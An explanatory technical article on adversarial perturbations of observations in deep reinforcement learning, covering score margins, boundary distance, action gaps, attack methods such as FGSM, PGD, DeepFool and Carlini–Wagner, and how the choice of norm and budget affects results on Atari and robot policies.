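# Adversarial perturbations of observations in deep reinforcement learning: smallest-margin directions and the loss of return

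## Neural policies, their observations and the perturbations applied to them

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network, called a policy, to act, for example to play a video game or control a simulated robot. At each step the policy receives an observation, such as the last few frames on the screen, and its output determines an action. Training adjusts the network's weights so that its actions earn more reward. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the observation, computed to make the policy choose a worse action.

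*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) gives an early example from the Atari game Pong. The policy chose a good move when given the original frames, but after Huang and colleagues shifted the pixel values slightly up or down, it missed the ball and lost the point. The shift was so small that it disappears when the image is stored in the usual 8-bit format. On a scale from 0 to 1, the format's 256 brightness levels are 1/255, or about 0.004, apart, and a shift of less than half that rounds back to the original level. The network worked with the unrounded values, so an attacker who could supply only ordinary 8-bit images could not have delivered the change.

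The idea came from image classification, where researchers call such inputs adversarial examples. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) traces the field to a 2014 paper by Szegedy and colleagues, who found that changes too slight for a person to see made a variety of models misclassify images. They also observed that an example designed against one classifier often causes errors in another classifier with the same task, a property called transferability. Unlike a classifier's error on a single image, a policy's error also changes which observations come next.

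### States, returns and values

The standard description of a reinforcement learning task is the Markov decision process. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, a reward function, a distribution over starting states and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. At each step, the policy selects an action, and the environment returns a reward and moves to a new state. The probabilities for the new state depend only on the current state and the action. A policy, written π, assigns a probability to every action in every state. A deterministic policy assigns probability 1 to one action in each state.

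The return is the sum of the rewards from some step onwards, with each later reward discounted a little more: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. Discounting is common in training, but experimenters often omit it when they report scores. For instance, Huang and colleagues averaged the undiscounted reward over ten episodes.

Three further quantities follow from the return:

- The value V(s) is the return to expect from state s if the policy chooses every action.
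- The action value, or Q-value, Q(s, a) is the return to expect if action a comes first and the policy chooses every action after that.
- The advantage A(s, a) is the difference Q(s, a) − V(s).

In a simplified game of Pong with γ = 0.9, the ball is close. Moving up meets it and wins a point (+1) two steps later, while staying put misses it and loses a point (−1) two steps later. Q(up) is therefore 0.9² × 1 = 0.81, and Q(stay) is −0.81. If the policy moves up nine times in ten, the value of the state is 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.648. The advantage of moving up is then 0.162, and that of staying put is −1.458. The value of the state is the average of the Q-values weighted by the policy's action probabilities, so when a policy usually chooses the good action, that action has a small advantage and a bad action has a large negative one.

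### From an observation to an action

A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates the value of each action and takes the action with the highest value. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained one on seven Atari games in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their network has one output for each valid action, 4 to 18 depending on the game, so a single pass through it gives all the values. Each output estimates the return from taking that action and then playing as well as possible. Mnih and colleagues replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1 during training, so these estimates are not in game points. During training the DQN took a random action with probability ε, which is unrelated to the perturbation size that the same letter usually denotes.

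Policy-gradient methods train the action probabilities directly, raising them for actions that turned out better than expected and lowering them for actions that turned out worse. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2016) introduced A3C, which runs many copies of the game in parallel and uses one network with two outputs. One output estimates V. The other gives each action a number z, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities: π(a) = exp(z_a) / Σ exp(z_b), with the sum over all actions. The policy then samples an action from these probabilities.

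TRPO, developed by Schulman and colleagues, limits how much one round of training can change the action probabilities. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, a simpler method with the same aim. PPO removes the incentive to move the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one outside a narrow range, such as 0.8 to 1.2. TRPO and PPO train networks differently from A3C, but the trained networks turn observations into actions in much the same way. The Atari experiments with PPO reused the A3C architecture.

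Q-values and logits are both action scores, but changes in them affect behaviour differently. A DQN's action stays the same until another action's score overtakes the highest one. In a policy that samples its actions, the probabilities change gradually with the logits. The difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of the two actions' probabilities, so a perturbation that reduces an action's lead from 2 to 1 reduces that ratio from about 7.4 to about 2.7. This changes the policy's behaviour even though the most probable action is still the same.

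Robots need continuous actions, such as the torque at each joint. The PPO network for simulated robots outputs the mean of a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, from which the policy draws its action. In the similar design that *Trust-PCL* (2017) describes, the spread of the distribution is a trained parameter that stays the same at every step. A perturbation moves the mean, and because the policy doesn't choose from a list of actions, there is no point at which the choice flips. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) measures the effect by the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. With a fixed spread and independent joints, it equals half the sum of the squared shifts in the mean, each measured in standard deviations.

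### What the observations contain

An Atari console produces colour frames of 210 × 160 pixels. Mnih and colleagues converted each frame to grey, shrank it and cropped it to 84 × 84, then stacked the last four frames as the input, because a single frame does not show which way a ball is moving. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes four stacked grey frames of 84 × 84 pixels as the typical input. *Shortest-Path Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Sparse Reward Tasks* (2021) divides each brightness value by 255, which puts every number between 0 and 1. The input has 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 numbers, and an adversary may alter each of them.

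Two details of this recipe matter for attacks. First, the policy commonly repeats each action for four frames, so one changed choice lasts that long. Second, successive observations overlap, because each new frame replaces only the oldest of the four in the stack. An adversary who edits the stack can change the same frame differently each time it appears, while one who tampers with the screen or camera can change each frame only once, and that change remains in every later observation that includes the frame.

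The observations of simulated robots are far shorter. The *Hopper* page of Gymnasium, a widely used library of test environments, describes a one-legged figure that observes 11 numbers and controls three torques. Five of the numbers are positions (the height of the torso and four angles) and six are velocities. One of the longer observations, in Gymnasium's *Humanoid*, has 348 numbers: 45 for the positions and velocities of body parts, 130 for mass and inertia, 78 for velocities based on the centre of mass, and 95 for forces. The length can also depend on the version of the task. EnvPool's *Mujoco (gym)* page lists 27 numbers for the current four-legged Ant and 111 for an older version that included contact forces.

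Pixels all share one scale, but the entries in a robot's observation are in metres, radians, metres per second and radians per second, so the size of a perturbation to them can be interpreted only if the experimenter states how they were scaled. In Hopper, for example, an episode ends by default when the torso tilts more than 0.2 radians. An error of 0.1 in that angle is half the tilt allowed, while an error of 0.1 in a velocity that can run from −10 to 10 is slight.

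### Score margin, boundary distance and action gap

Suppose a policy chooses action a at some observation, and b is another action. Three quantities describe how robust that choice is and how much it matters. Writers on robustness often call both the score margin and the boundary distance the "margin".

The score margin is the score of a minus the score of b, computed directly from the network's output and in the same units as the scores. The boundary distance is the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the policy choose an action other than a. It is measured in the units of the observation and depends on the norm used to measure the perturbation's size, such as the largest change to any one pixel or the Euclidean length. The action gap is Q(s, a) − Q(s, b), where Q is the policy's true action-value function rather than the network's estimate of it. It is the expected return lost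 by taking b once instead of a and then following the policy.

One of these quantities can easily change while the others stay the same. Multiplying every output of a DQN by ten makes each score margin ten times larger, but the policy still chooses the same actions, so the boundary distance and the action gap don't change. The boundary distance also depends on how steeply the scores change with the perturbation. A margin of 1 that shrinks at a rate of 500 per unit of perturbation reaches zero at 0.002, while a margin of 0.1 that shrinks at a rate of 5 reaches zero at 0.02, so the larger margin is easier to overturn in this case.

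The action gap depends on the game. In the simplified Pong above, the gap is 0.81 − (−0.81) = 1.62 when the ball is close. When the ball is still at the far side, the policy has time to recover from one wrong move and still win the point, so the gap is zero. A network might have the same score margin in both situations.

A DQN's scores are estimated action values, so its score margin is an estimate of an action gap, though possibly a poor one. *Robust Action Gap Increasing with Clipped Advantage Learning* (2022) defines the gap as the difference between the value of the optimal action and the values of the others, which matches the definition above only when the policy itself plays optimally. *Increasing the Action Gap* (2015) reports experiments in which the size of this gap was central to how well policies perform when they act on approximate values. This is because a small error in the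 estimates is enough to put the actions in the wrong order when their true values lie close together. However, a single mistake of this kind loses little return when the gap is small. An adversary therefore does the most damage with a single change where the boundary is near and the gap is wide. Logits have no such link to reward, because they encode how probable the policy makes each action.

### What the adversary can change and know

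A threat model specifies what an attacker may alter and what the attacker knows. Zhang and colleagues formalise a model in which the adversary replaces the observation of the true state s with another, ν(s), from a permitted set. The policy chooses its action based on ν(s), but the reward and the next state depend on that action and the true state s. In Pong, for example, the policy sees a slightly altered image while the ball's actual course is unchanged. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a car that drives into a wall because it planned its route from a faulty GPS position.

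The permitted set usually contains every observation within a distance ε of the true one, where ε is the adversary's budget. The adversary can induce only the actions that the policy would choose for some observation in this set.

The attack takes place after training, when the policy's weights are fixed. Zhang and colleagues point out that if the adversary also follows a fixed rule, the policy and the adversary together amount to a single policy in the original environment. The loss of return is then the difference in return between the unattacked policy and this combined one. Both act in the same Markov decision process, so the ordinary definitions of V, Q and advantage apply to both.

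Other attacks on reinforcement learning do not directly perturb a trained policy's observations. An attack on the dynamics alters the environment itself, such as a robot's mass or the friction under its feet, while the policy still receives accurate observations. Poisoning, as Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, corrupts data during training, so that the policy learns the wrong behavior. An adversarial opponent is another player in a shared environment who can affect the policy's observations only through its own actions. In work by Gleave and colleagues, a simulated humanoid that never stood up still beat a trained runner in 86% of episodes.

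Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box adversary has the policy's architecture and weights, so it can compute exactly how each score responds to each pixel. A black-box adversary lacks the weights, but the term covers different situations. In one setting tested by Huang and colleagues, the adversary knew the training algorithm and the architecture and lacked only the random starting weights. In another, it did not know the algorithm either. Both adversaries could use the game, so they trained their own policies, computed perturbations against them and relied on transferability to mislead the target. Gleave and colleagues also call their setting black-box, but their attacker could play against the target policy without limit and observe its actions.

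## Finding the direction of smallest margin at one observation

The boundary distance is easy to calculate when every action score is a linear function of the observation. Most attacks on real networks start from this case and correct for the network's nonlinearity.

### Linear scores

Suppose each action k has the score f_k(x) = w_k·x + c_k, where the observation x is a list of n numbers, w_k is a list of n weights and c_k is a constant. The policy chooses action a, and b is a rival. Let m be the score margin f_a(x) − f_b(x), and let g = w_b − w_a, which is the gradient of f_b − f_a. Adding a perturbation δ to the observation reduces the margin by g·δ, the sum g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ. The two actions tie when g·δ = m, so the boundary distance to b is the size of the smallest δ for which g·δ = m.

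That size depends on the norm. The ℓ∞ norm of δ is its largest absolute entry, the ℓ2 norm is its Euclidean length, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of its absolute entries. For each norm there is a dual norm, written ‖g‖\*, which is the largest value g·δ can take when δ has size 1. A perturbation of size r can then reduce the margin by at most r‖g‖\*. Reaching the tie requires r‖g‖\* to be at least m, which gives

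distance to b = m / ‖g‖\*

Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, prove this for every ℓp norm with p ≥ 1. The dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, the dual of ℓ1 is ℓ∞, and ℓ2 is its own dual. The perturbations that reach the boundary at this distance are:

- **ℓ∞:** δ = (m/‖g‖₁) sign(g). Every entry changes by the same amount, upwards where g is positive and downwards where it is negative.
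- **ℓ2:** δ = (m/‖g‖₂²) g. Each entry changes in proportion to its gradient.
- **ℓ1:** δᵢ = m/gᵢ for the entry with the largest absolute gradient, and zero for the rest.

With several rivals, the boundary distance of the observation is the smallest of the distances to each of them.

The formula does not account for the limits on pixel values. A black pixel cannot get darker, and no pixel can change by more than 1 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the whole ℓ1 change may not fit in one pixel. Huang and colleagues therefore moved the pixel with the largest gradient to its limit, then the pixel with the next largest, until they had used up the ℓ1 budget. In one Pong frame, this produced a fake ball below the real one.

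### The nearest action depends on the norm

Suppose an observation has four numbers and the chosen action has two alternatives. Action B has a margin of 1.2 and gradient (3, 0, 0, 0). Action C has a margin of 2 and gradient (2, −2, 2, 2).

Only the first number in the observation affects B's margin, so all three dual norms of the margin's gradient equal 3, and the distance is 1.2/3 = 0.4 whichever norm measures the perturbation. For C, the margin is 2 and the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms of the gradient are 8, 4 and 2, so the corresponding distances are 0.25, 0.5 and 1.

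| | ℓ∞ distance | ℓ2 distance | ℓ1 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action B (margin 1.2) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Action C (margin 2) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Nearest action | C | B | B |

B is the runner-up because it has the smaller margin, but C is nearer under the ℓ∞ norm. The perturbation (0.25, −0.25, 0.25, 0.25) brings C level with the chosen action, while B still trails by 1.2 − 0.75 = 0.45. All four changes help C, but the ℓ∞ norm is only 0.25 because it is the size of the largest change. The ℓ1 norm is 1 because it adds the sizes of all four. Checking only the runner-up under ℓ∞ would give a boundary distance of 0.4, which is 60% too large.

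### Why random noise is weak

An ℓ2 step of length r along g reduces the margin by r‖g‖₂. The squared components of a random unit vector in n dimensions sum to 1 and so average 1/n, which means its component along g is typically about 1/√n in size. A random step of length r therefore typically changes the margin by about r‖g‖₂/√n, and half the time it increases the margin. An Atari observation has 28,224 numbers, so √n is 168, and the step along g changes the margin about 168 times as much as a typical random step. Trying many random directions helps little, because only about one in 30,000 reduces the margin by at least four times the typical amount, and four times that amount is still only 1/42 of the reduction from the step along g.

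*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves the √n relation for linear classifiers. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extend it to boundaries that are only slightly curved. The curvature they allow shrinks in proportion to 1/n, which is strict for an input the size of an Atari observation, but they report that the relation held accurately for the deep image classifiers they tested.

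Fawzi and colleagues also consider an adversary who can choose the best perturbation within a random k-dimensional subspace. This adversary needs a perturbation about √(n/k) times the distance to the boundary. In an Atari observation, an adversary who controlled 282 random directions, or 1% of the dimensions, would thus need a perturbation ten times the minimum, compared with 168 times for a single random direction.

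Under ℓ∞, the best perturbation's advantage over random noise depends on how the gradient is spread over the pixels. The best perturbation of size r reduces the margin by r‖g‖₁, while raising or lowering every pixel by r at random typically changes it by r‖g‖₂. The ratio of these changes, ‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂, is √n only if all the gradient's entries have the same absolute size. If the entries follow a bell curve, the ratio is about 134 for an Atari observation. For action B above, it is 1, and random signs do as well as the best perturbation half the time. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (2018) derives the √n relation for linear classifiers with random weights, for which a gradient like B's is very unlikely.

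Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argue that adversarial examples arise mainly because many small effects add up. Under ℓ∞, the effect of an aligned perturbation is its size times the average absolute gradient times n. If the gradient entries of an Atari policy averaged 0.05 in absolute value, changing every pixel by 0.001 would shift the score difference by 0.001 × 0.05 × 28,224, or about 1.4. Their experiments with handwritten digits also show that random noise barely resembles an aligned perturbation. A network they trained on images with random noise of ±ε at each pixel still misclassified 86.2% of images perturbed along the signs of the gradient, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise.

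### Fixed budgets: the fast gradient sign method

For a real network, the gradient g changes from one observation to the next. Backpropagation, which computes gradients during training, can also compute the gradient of any score with respect to the observation. A linear function with that gradient approximates the network near the observation. Huang and colleagues note that deep networks are often piecewise linear with surprisingly large pieces. The boundary formula is exact if the nearest tie lies on the same piece as the observation.

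Some methods fix the size of the perturbation and look for the most harmful one within it. The simplest is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced for image classifiers. It raises the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. A policy's observations come without correct labels, so Huang and colleagues used the policy's own top action instead, on the assumption that a well-trained policy usually chooses well. Their procedure has four steps:

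1. Run the policy on the clean observation and note its most probable action, a.
2. Calculate the loss J = −log π(a).
3. Backpropagate to find ∇J, the gradient of J with respect to every number in the observation.
4. Add ε to each number with a positive gradient and subtract ε from each with a negative one, so that the perturbation is ε sign(∇J).

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. For a two-class linear classifier (logistic regression), it finds exactly the most damaging perturbation of a given ℓ∞ size. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rose from 1.6% to 99% when they applied FGSM with ε = 0.25.

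The step must also suit the norm that bounds the perturbation. Korkmaz (2022), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, writes FGSM as the gradient divided by its own norm and multiplied by ε. This is the best first-order step under ℓ2. Under ℓ∞, it changes only the pixel with the largest gradient by the full ε, while taking the sign of the gradient instead changes every pixel by ε.

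A deep Q-network needs one modification because its policy is deterministic. Its action probabilities are all 0 or 1, and a tiny change to the observation almost never alters them, so their gradient is zero at almost every observation even though the Q-values vary smoothly. Huang and colleagues obtained a usable gradient by passing the Q-values through a softmax with temperature 1, which means without rescaling them first. They used the softmax only to calculate the perturbation, and the policy stayed deterministic. *Online Robustness Training for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Fischer, Stalder and colleagues, 2019) also treats Q-values as logits when calculating attacks.

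### When the cross-entropy gradient points elsewhere

FGSM follows the gradient of the loss, which is not always the smallest-margin direction. For softmax probabilities, the gradient of −log π(a) is

∇J = Σ π(b) g_b, summed over every action b other than a,

where g_b is the gradient of b's score minus a's score. The loss gradient is thus an average of the directions towards the rivals, with their current probabilities as weights. With only two actions there is one term, and it points in the smallest-margin direction under every norm. The same is nearly true with more actions if one rival has almost all the remaining probability and is also the nearest.

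In the example above, the chosen action has a probability of about 0.70, B has 0.21 and C has 0.09. The weighted sum of their gradients is (0.82, −0.19, 0.19, 0.19). Under ℓ∞ only the signs matter, and they match those of the smallest-margin direction, which is towards C, so FGSM changes the action at 0.25, the distance to the boundary. Under ℓ2 a step along the weighted sum first reaches a tie with B at a length of about 0.43, while the distance to the boundary is 0.40.

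The error can be much larger when the gradients for competing actions point in opposite directions. Suppose a Pong policy gives the highest probability to staying put, and the actions "up" and "down" have equal probabilities and exactly opposite gradients. Their terms cancel, so ∇J is zero, even though a short step in either direction would change the action.

The softmax weights also depend on the scale of the scores. Multiplying a Q-network's outputs by a positive constant changes these weights but not the network's behaviour. If the Q-values differ by only about 0.01, every rival gets nearly the same weight at temperature 1, and ∇J is close to a plain average over all of them. A lower temperature concentrates the weight on the runner-up, which, as the example shows, need not be the nearest action. If every rival trails by more than about 104 at temperature 1, their probabilities round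 to zero in 32-bit arithmetic and the computed gradient is again zero.

Calculating g_b separately for each rival avoids these problems. An Atari game has at most 18 actions, so this takes at most 18 backward passes, and the boundary formula gives the nearest rival to a first approximation. The calculation should use logits or Q-values rather than probabilities. With two actions and linear logits, applying the formula to the logits gives the exact distance, m/‖g‖\*. Applying it to the two probabilities gives sinh(m)/‖g‖\*, which is about 15 times too large for a margin of 5, because softmax flattens out as one action becomes nearly certain.

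### Fixed budgets: projected gradient descent

A single step uses only the gradient at the clean observation. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and calculates the gradient again after each:

δ ← clip(δ + α sign(∇J(x + δ)), −ε, ε)

Here α is the step size, and clipping each entry to between −ε and ε is the projection that keeps the perturbation within an ℓ∞ budget. For an ℓ2 budget, the experimenter steps along the gradient itself and shrinks any δ longer than ε back to length ε. In both cases the pixels must also stay between 0 and 1.

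Fischer and colleagues divided the budget into k equal steps of ε/k, with k = 4 in some of their tests. With steps this short, a pixel reaches the limit only if its gradient has the same sign at every step. If the sign differs for one of the four steps, the pixel changes by only ε/2 in total. Longer steps let a pixel reverse direction and still reach the limit, but they require the projection.

The budget affects how well the first gradient predicts the final direction. In experiments on two sets of small images, *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) reports that the perturbations PGD found became less correlated with the gradient at the clean image as the budget grew, and some pointed partly against it. From random starting points within the budget, however, the loss rose fairly consistently and soon levelled off. Random starts can therefore expose a search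 that has stopped early, but they require repeating the search. According to *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025), a strong PGD attack may need thousands of iterations to estimate a classifier's robustness accurately. Attacking every step of a long episode multiplies those iterations by the number of steps.

PGD can maximise quantities other than cross-entropy. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack by Zhang and colleagues that maximises the KL divergence between the policy's action distributions before and after the perturbation. This divergence has its minimum value, zero, at the clean observation. Its gradient there is therefore also zero, so the search must start from a slightly perturbed observation.

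The KL divergence can also be used for a robot's continuous actions, which have no boundaries between them. If the policy's spread is fixed, a small perturbation δ shifts the mean action by approximately Jδ. Here J is the Jacobian, not the loss, and its entries give the rate at which each component of the mean changes with each number in the observation. The most effective ℓ2 direction is the one stretched most by J after each row is divided by that component's standard deviation. This direction is the leading right singular vector of the scaled matrix, and it is the counterpart of the smallest-margin direction for continuous actions.

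### Finding the smallest perturbation: repeated linear steps

Other methods search for the smallest perturbation that changes the action, instead of fixing the size in advance. The most direct is *DeepFool*, which Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) developed for image classifiers. It applies the linear formula repeatedly. When actions replace classes, each round calculates the margin and gradient for every rival action, finds the nearest linear boundary and moves to it. The method stops when the chosen action changes.

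Suppose that the margin along some direction is e^(−t) − 0.5 after a step of length t. At t = 0 the margin is 0.5 and falls at a rate of 1 per unit, so the first linear estimate of the distance to the boundary is 0.5. At that point the margin is still 0.107 and falls at a rate of 0.607, so the second estimate is 0.676. The third is 0.6930, and the true distance is 0.6931. In this example the estimates approach the boundary without reaching it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues saw the same behaviour in practice and multiplied the final perturbation by 1.02 to cross the boundary.

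DeepFool's search is greedy, because each round moves toward whichever boundary looks nearest from the current point, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues give no guarantee that it finds the smallest perturbation. On six image classifiers, FGSM's average perturbation was about 3.5 to 25 times as large as DeepFool's in ℓ2 norm. Part of this gap comes from how they compared the two methods. They measured perturbations in ℓ2, although FGSM is designed for ℓ∞. They also gave FGSM the same ε for every image in a dataset, large enough to make the classifier misclassify 90% of them, although many images would have needed a smaller one.

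### Finding the smallest perturbation: the Carlini–Wagner method

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, search for the smallest perturbation by optimisation. Their method picks a target class and looks for the closest input that the network assigns to it. The condition that the network must choose the target is difficult to impose directly, so they replace it with a penalty. For a policy with target action b, the problem becomes

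minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · max(0, highest score among the other actions − score of b),

where the scores are those at x + δ, the pixels must stay between 0 and 1, and c sets the weight of the penalty.

In the linear example, a small c gives δ = (c/2)g for action B. With c = 0.1 this is (0.15, 0, 0, 0), which leaves a margin of 0.75 and does not change the action. Once c reaches 2m/‖g‖₂² = 0.267, the solution is (0.4, 0, 0, 0), which is on the boundary. It stays there for any larger c, because the penalty is zero from the boundary onwards and going further would make δ larger. In a real network the right c varies between observations, so the method solves the problem for several values and keeps the smallest perturbation that succeeds.

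Szegedy and colleagues had earlier used cross-entropy as the penalty. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) explains that the margin penalty has an advantage because only the distance remains to minimise once the network chooses the target. Cross-entropy keeps falling as the target becomes more probable, so minimising it can push the solution well past the boundary.

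To find the nearest rival action, an experimenter can run the method once for each rival and keep the smallest result. Carlini and Wagner describe a single search for any wrong class as more efficient but often less accurate. The four-number example shows how such a search can fail under ℓ∞. If it always tries to raise the score of the current runner-up, it starts with B, changes only the first number and stops at 0.4, missing C at 0.25.

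The distance to the boundary is at most the size of any perturbation that changes the action. It could be less, because the search may have missed a smaller perturbation. Carlini and Wagner found adversarial examples for every image they tried against networks trained with a defence called defensive distillation, although earlier attacks on such networks had succeeded in only 0.5% of attempts. A large estimated distance may therefore mean either that the policy is robust or only that the search was poor.

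The elastic-net attack, which *EAD* (2017) introduced, adds the ℓ1 norm to the quantity that the search minimises. *On The Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information* (2018) writes the full objective as the penalty plus ‖δ‖₂² + β‖δ‖₁, so β = 0 gives the Carlini–Wagner method. The extra term sets to zero any change whose gradient is too small to justify it. Consider a rival with margin 1.2 and gradient (3, 1, 1, 1):

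| β | Smallest perturbation | ℓ2 norm | ℓ1 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.30, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10) | 0.35 | 0.6 |
| 0.2 | (0.35, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05) | 0.36 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | (0.40, 0, 0, 0) | 0.40 | 0.4 |

As β rises, the perturbation becomes sparser, with a much smaller ℓ1 norm and a slightly larger ℓ2 norm. The optimisation passes through many successful perturbations, so the experimenter must also choose which to keep. One rule selects the perturbation with the lowest combined ℓ2 and ℓ1 penalty, and another selects the one with the lowest ℓ1 norm alone. Two experiments with the same β can therefore yield different perturbations.

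### From a smallest perturbation to an attack of a given size

FGSM and PGD test whether the action changes within a chosen ε, while DeepFool, Carlini–Wagner and the elastic-net attack estimate the distance to the boundary. Running PGD at several values of ε to narrow down the smallest one that changes the action also gives an estimate of that distance.

A perturbation that just reaches the boundary has a limited effect on a policy that samples its actions. In the four-number example, (0.4, 0, 0, 0) makes B as likely as the original action, whose probability falls from 70% to 43%. Doubling the perturbation reduces that probability to 20%. *Stop Walking in Circles!* notes that, for classifiers, maximising cross-entropy aims to make the model as confident as possible in a wrong answer. FGSM and PGD therefore continue past the tie, which makes them better suited to attacking a sampling policy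 than a method that stops at the boundary.

Experiments on policies often combine the two approaches. In *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) used the Carlini–Wagner method with an ℓ∞ measure but stopped the optimiser once the perturbation was below 0.007, or about 1.8 brightness levels out of 255. The perturbations are therefore small, but their sizes do not estimate the distance to the boundary.

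Korkmaz uses the Carlini–Wagner and elastic-net methods to find a direction, then rescales the perturbation to a fixed ℓ2 size, so the same direction can also be applied to other observations. For linear scores, a longer step in the smallest-margin direction always increases the rival's lead over the original action. In a real network, the boundary may curve, and the longer step can end where the policy chooses its original action again. The experimenter therefore has to check the action again after rescaling.

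## Choosing the norm and the size of the perturbation

An adversary's budget consists of a norm and a number ε. The same ε allows very different changes under different norms, and its meaning also depends on whether the observations are pixels or a robot's sensor readings.

### What each norm allows

An ℓ∞ budget lets the adversary change every number in the observation slightly. Large changes use a disproportionate share of an ℓ2 budget, which is sometimes described as a limit on total energy. Changing one pixel by 0.1 uses as much of it as changing 100 pixels by 0.01 each. Under an ℓ1 budget, the same change uses as much as changing ten pixels by 0.01 each.

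Some experimenters measure a perturbation by how many numbers in the observation it changes, regardless of the size of each change. They call this count ℓ0, although it isn't strictly a norm, because doubling a perturbation doesn't change the count.

The table gives the sizes of four changes to an Atari observation of 28,224 numbers between 0 and 1.

| Change | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | ℓ0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
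| Every number moves by 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.168 | 28.2 | 28,224 |
| One number goes from black to white | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 28 numbers go from black to white | 1 | 5.3 | 28 | 28 |
| A white 4 × 4 square on black moves one pixel sideways in all four frames | 1 | 5.7 | 32 | 32 |

The first and third changes have almost the same ℓ1 size, but their ℓ∞ sizes differ by a factor of 1,000.

### Matching budgets across norms

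To compare norms, Huang and colleagues gave each adversary the budget needed to change every number in the observation by ε. For d numbers, the budget is ε under ℓ∞, ε√d under ℓ2 and εd under ℓ1. For an Atari observation and ε = 0.001, the budgets are 0.001, 0.168 and 28.2. The ℓ2 adversary could use its whole budget to change one number by 0.168, or about 43 of the 255 steps between black and white. The ℓ1 adversary could switch 28 numbers between black and white, such as seven pixels in each of the four frames.

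Budgets matched in this way differ in strength. Every perturbation within the ℓ∞ budget is also within the ℓ2 budget, and every one within the ℓ2 budget is also within the ℓ1 budget. The best ℓ1 attack therefore does at least as much damage as the best attack under either other norm.

Under the linear approximation, if the gradient's entries are normally distributed, the best ℓ2 perturbation reduces the score margin by about 1.25 times as much as the best ℓ∞ perturbation. The best ℓ1 perturbation reduces it by roughly four times as much, because it changes only the pixels with the largest gradients. However, the approximation is less reliable when a pixel changes from black to white.

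### Huang and colleagues' white-box experiment

Huang and colleagues tested all three versions of FGSM, the one-step gradient attack, on Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They trained five policies for each game with each of DQN, TRPO and A3C, starting from different random weights. They kept the policies that scored within 80% of the maximum over the last ten training iterations, up to three for each game and algorithm. Some combinations, such as Seaquest with A3C, had only one. All the policies used the same network architecture, and each reported return is an average over ten episodes.

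The attacks lowered the return in every game and for every algorithm. In many cases, an ℓ∞ perturbation with ε = 0.001 cut the return by at least half. The ℓ1 attacks reduced the return the most at the same ε, as expected from how the budgets were matched.

DQN policies were often the most vulnerable, especially to ℓ∞ perturbations in Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. This is weak evidence that the algorithm itself is more vulnerable. Huang and colleagues trained the TRPO and A3C policies for 200 million steps each but trained the DQN policies for two days rather than a fixed number of steps, so the amount of training could explain some of the difference. Chance could also explain some of it, because they tested at most three policies for each game and algorithm.

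A fall in return also doesn't prove that the direction of the perturbation matters, because random noise of the same size might lower the return by a similar amount. Inkawhich, Chen and Li (2019), in *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that small uniform random noise considerably lowered the scores of trained Atari policies. They suggest that the policies had overfitted to game frames, which lack the noise and changes in lighting of natural images. To separate the effect of the attack from that of noise, they trained policies with random noise before attacking them.

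The random noise should also have the same norm as the attack. In an Atari observation, noise drawn uniformly between −ε and ε has an ℓ2 norm of about 97ε, while an FGSM perturbation that changes every number by ε has an ℓ2 norm of 168ε. Randomly adding or subtracting ε for each number gives noise with the same size as the FGSM perturbation in every norm.

Inkawhich and colleagues illustrate their attacks on Pong with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03 and an ℓ2 budget of 2.4. Huang and colleagues' rule would pair 0.03 with an ℓ2 budget of 5.04, so the relative strength of ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks in different papers can depend on how the experimenters paired the budgets.

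### Changes smaller than one grey level

As in the Pong example at the start, a change of 0.001 disappears when the image is stored in 8-bit form, because one grey level is 1/255, or about 0.0039, and the change is only about a quarter of that.

A perturbation of size ε = 0.001 is invisible, but an attacker must add it after the software has rescaled the numbers and before the network receives them. Someone with that much access could often replace the policy's action directly. Results at this size are therefore better evidence about the network's sensitivity than about a likely attack.

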